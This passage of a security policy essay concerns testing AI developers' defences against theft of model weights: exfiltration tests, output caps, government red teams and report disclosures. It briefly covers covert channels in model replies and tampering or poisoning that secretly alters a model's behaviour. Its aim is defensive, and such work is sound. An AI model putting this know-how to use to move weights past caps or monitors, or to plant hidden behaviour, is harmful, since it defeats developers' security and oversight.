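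Some test leaks should run at busy times. Brown and colleagues expect unusual traffic to stand out because inference servers do one predictable job, but they add that the load varies a lot and could hide an attacker's activity.

After the separate tests, at least one team should go through every step in a single run, keeping the accounts it has gained and any suspicion it has raised. Tests that start afresh at each step don't show how earlier steps affect later ones. For example, an intruder who has already triggered two minor alerts may be easier to catch during the transfer, while one who has taken over the monitoring system may be harder.

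### Required tests and government red teams

Periodic tests of this general kind are already a standard security requirement. SC-7(10), a control in the catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose. NIST's discussion of the control lists methods of prevention, including comparing traffic with its expected volume and type, and looking for hidden messages. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the control in the SL5 draft and add the hardware cap, but they don't set a frequency for the tests.

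The Gouvernement du Québec's *Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026) requires tests under the same control every year and after any significant change. The compliance site myctrl.tools reproduces a supplier requirement for tests at the network boundary at least every 12 months, through both authorised and covert channels. Covert channels matter because a thief might hide weights in a model's ordinary replies.

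For an AI developer, the rule about significant changes may matter more than the annual date, because a smaller model, a new data centre, or a chatbot that starts to send video could each make an existing cap too high.

SC-7(10) doesn't say how much data a test must try to move, so on a literal reading a developer could comply by emailing a one-kilobyte flag to an outside address once a year. An AI developer's version of the control should require tests to try to move at least as much data as the smallest useful copy of the developer's best model.

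Finding someone to carry out the tests is a separate problem, because few private firms can imitate a leading state. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart suggested that the US government fund red-teaming by its intelligence agencies. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, develop a similar idea in more detail. Teams from the agencies would try to break into developers' training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms would separately try to corrupt models, using replicas to avoid ruining an expensive training run. Banerjee and Aarne admit they aren't sure replicas are realistic enough.

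The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with tampering, in which an attacker secretly changes a model's behaviour. An attacker can sometimes do this without breaking in, by planting poisoned text in public sources that a developer uses for training. Tampering with the developer's own data or systems requires a break-in, but even then the attacker doesn't have to take terabytes out. The agencies' exercises would therefore produce good evidence about whether an attacker can reach the weights, and perhaps about whether they can read them, but none about whether they can transfer them out, unless someone added a dummy for the team to extract.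 That would be a small addition to a programme that already had an intelligence agency's team inside the cluster.

Their plan for the private firms would also suit tests of weight theft. The testers start with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then lose these advantages over later rounds until the defenders can stop them. In a transfer test, this would show how much a cap achieves on its own. If the testers can't get the dummy out even with every advantage, the developer learns a lot, which is unusual for a failed attempt.

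Banerjee and Aarne cite a precedent for the opposite case, the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency team attacked American military networks and simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. The team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and still found the defences inadequate. Success by a deliberately limited team is strong evidence of weakness, since a better attacker could have done at least as much. If the team had failed, that would have been little evidence that the defences could withstand a foreign state.

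Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified, with anonymised lessons shared with the participating companies. Secrecy would protect developers from attackers copying the methods, but customers and the public would have to trust findings they couldn't check. Developers might also worry that an intelligence agency would keep some of the flaws it found for its own use, and this concern would have to be addressed before companies volunteered.

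### What a report should disclose

Nevo argues that a test meant to reassure outsiders needs an outside team. It also needs a report that makes clear which factor the team tested. The following list is a suggestion based on the problems described so far, and no regulator requires it.

- The flag, how the developer confirmed its capture, and whether the same access rules and encryption protected the real weights.
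- Where the team started, every privilege or leg-up it received, and whether it worked on the production cluster or a replica.
- The kind of attacker the team imitated, its size, its time and budget, its use of AI agents, and who employed it.
- What was off limits, such as employees, buildings, cloud partners or backups.
- The number of attempts, the furthest step that each one reached, and why it ended there.
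- The largest volume of data that left, how long that took, the kind of exit, and the volume as a share of the smallest useful copy of the weights.
- Whether the defenders knew about the test, when they first noticed it, and when they cut the connection.
- Whether the team earned more for staying hidden.
- The date, and any major change to the model or the network since then.

Some of these details would help a thief. An intruder who knew the exact rate of a cap would know how slowly to work, and the name of an unprotected exit would be even more useful. But a developer could give the full list to an outside evaluator and publish a shorter statement. For example, the developer could report that a team with administrator access spent two weeks trying to move a dummy out of the production cluster, and that less than 1% of a compressed copy had left when staff cut the connection. Outsiders would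 learn more about transfer from that than from any account an AI developer has published so far.
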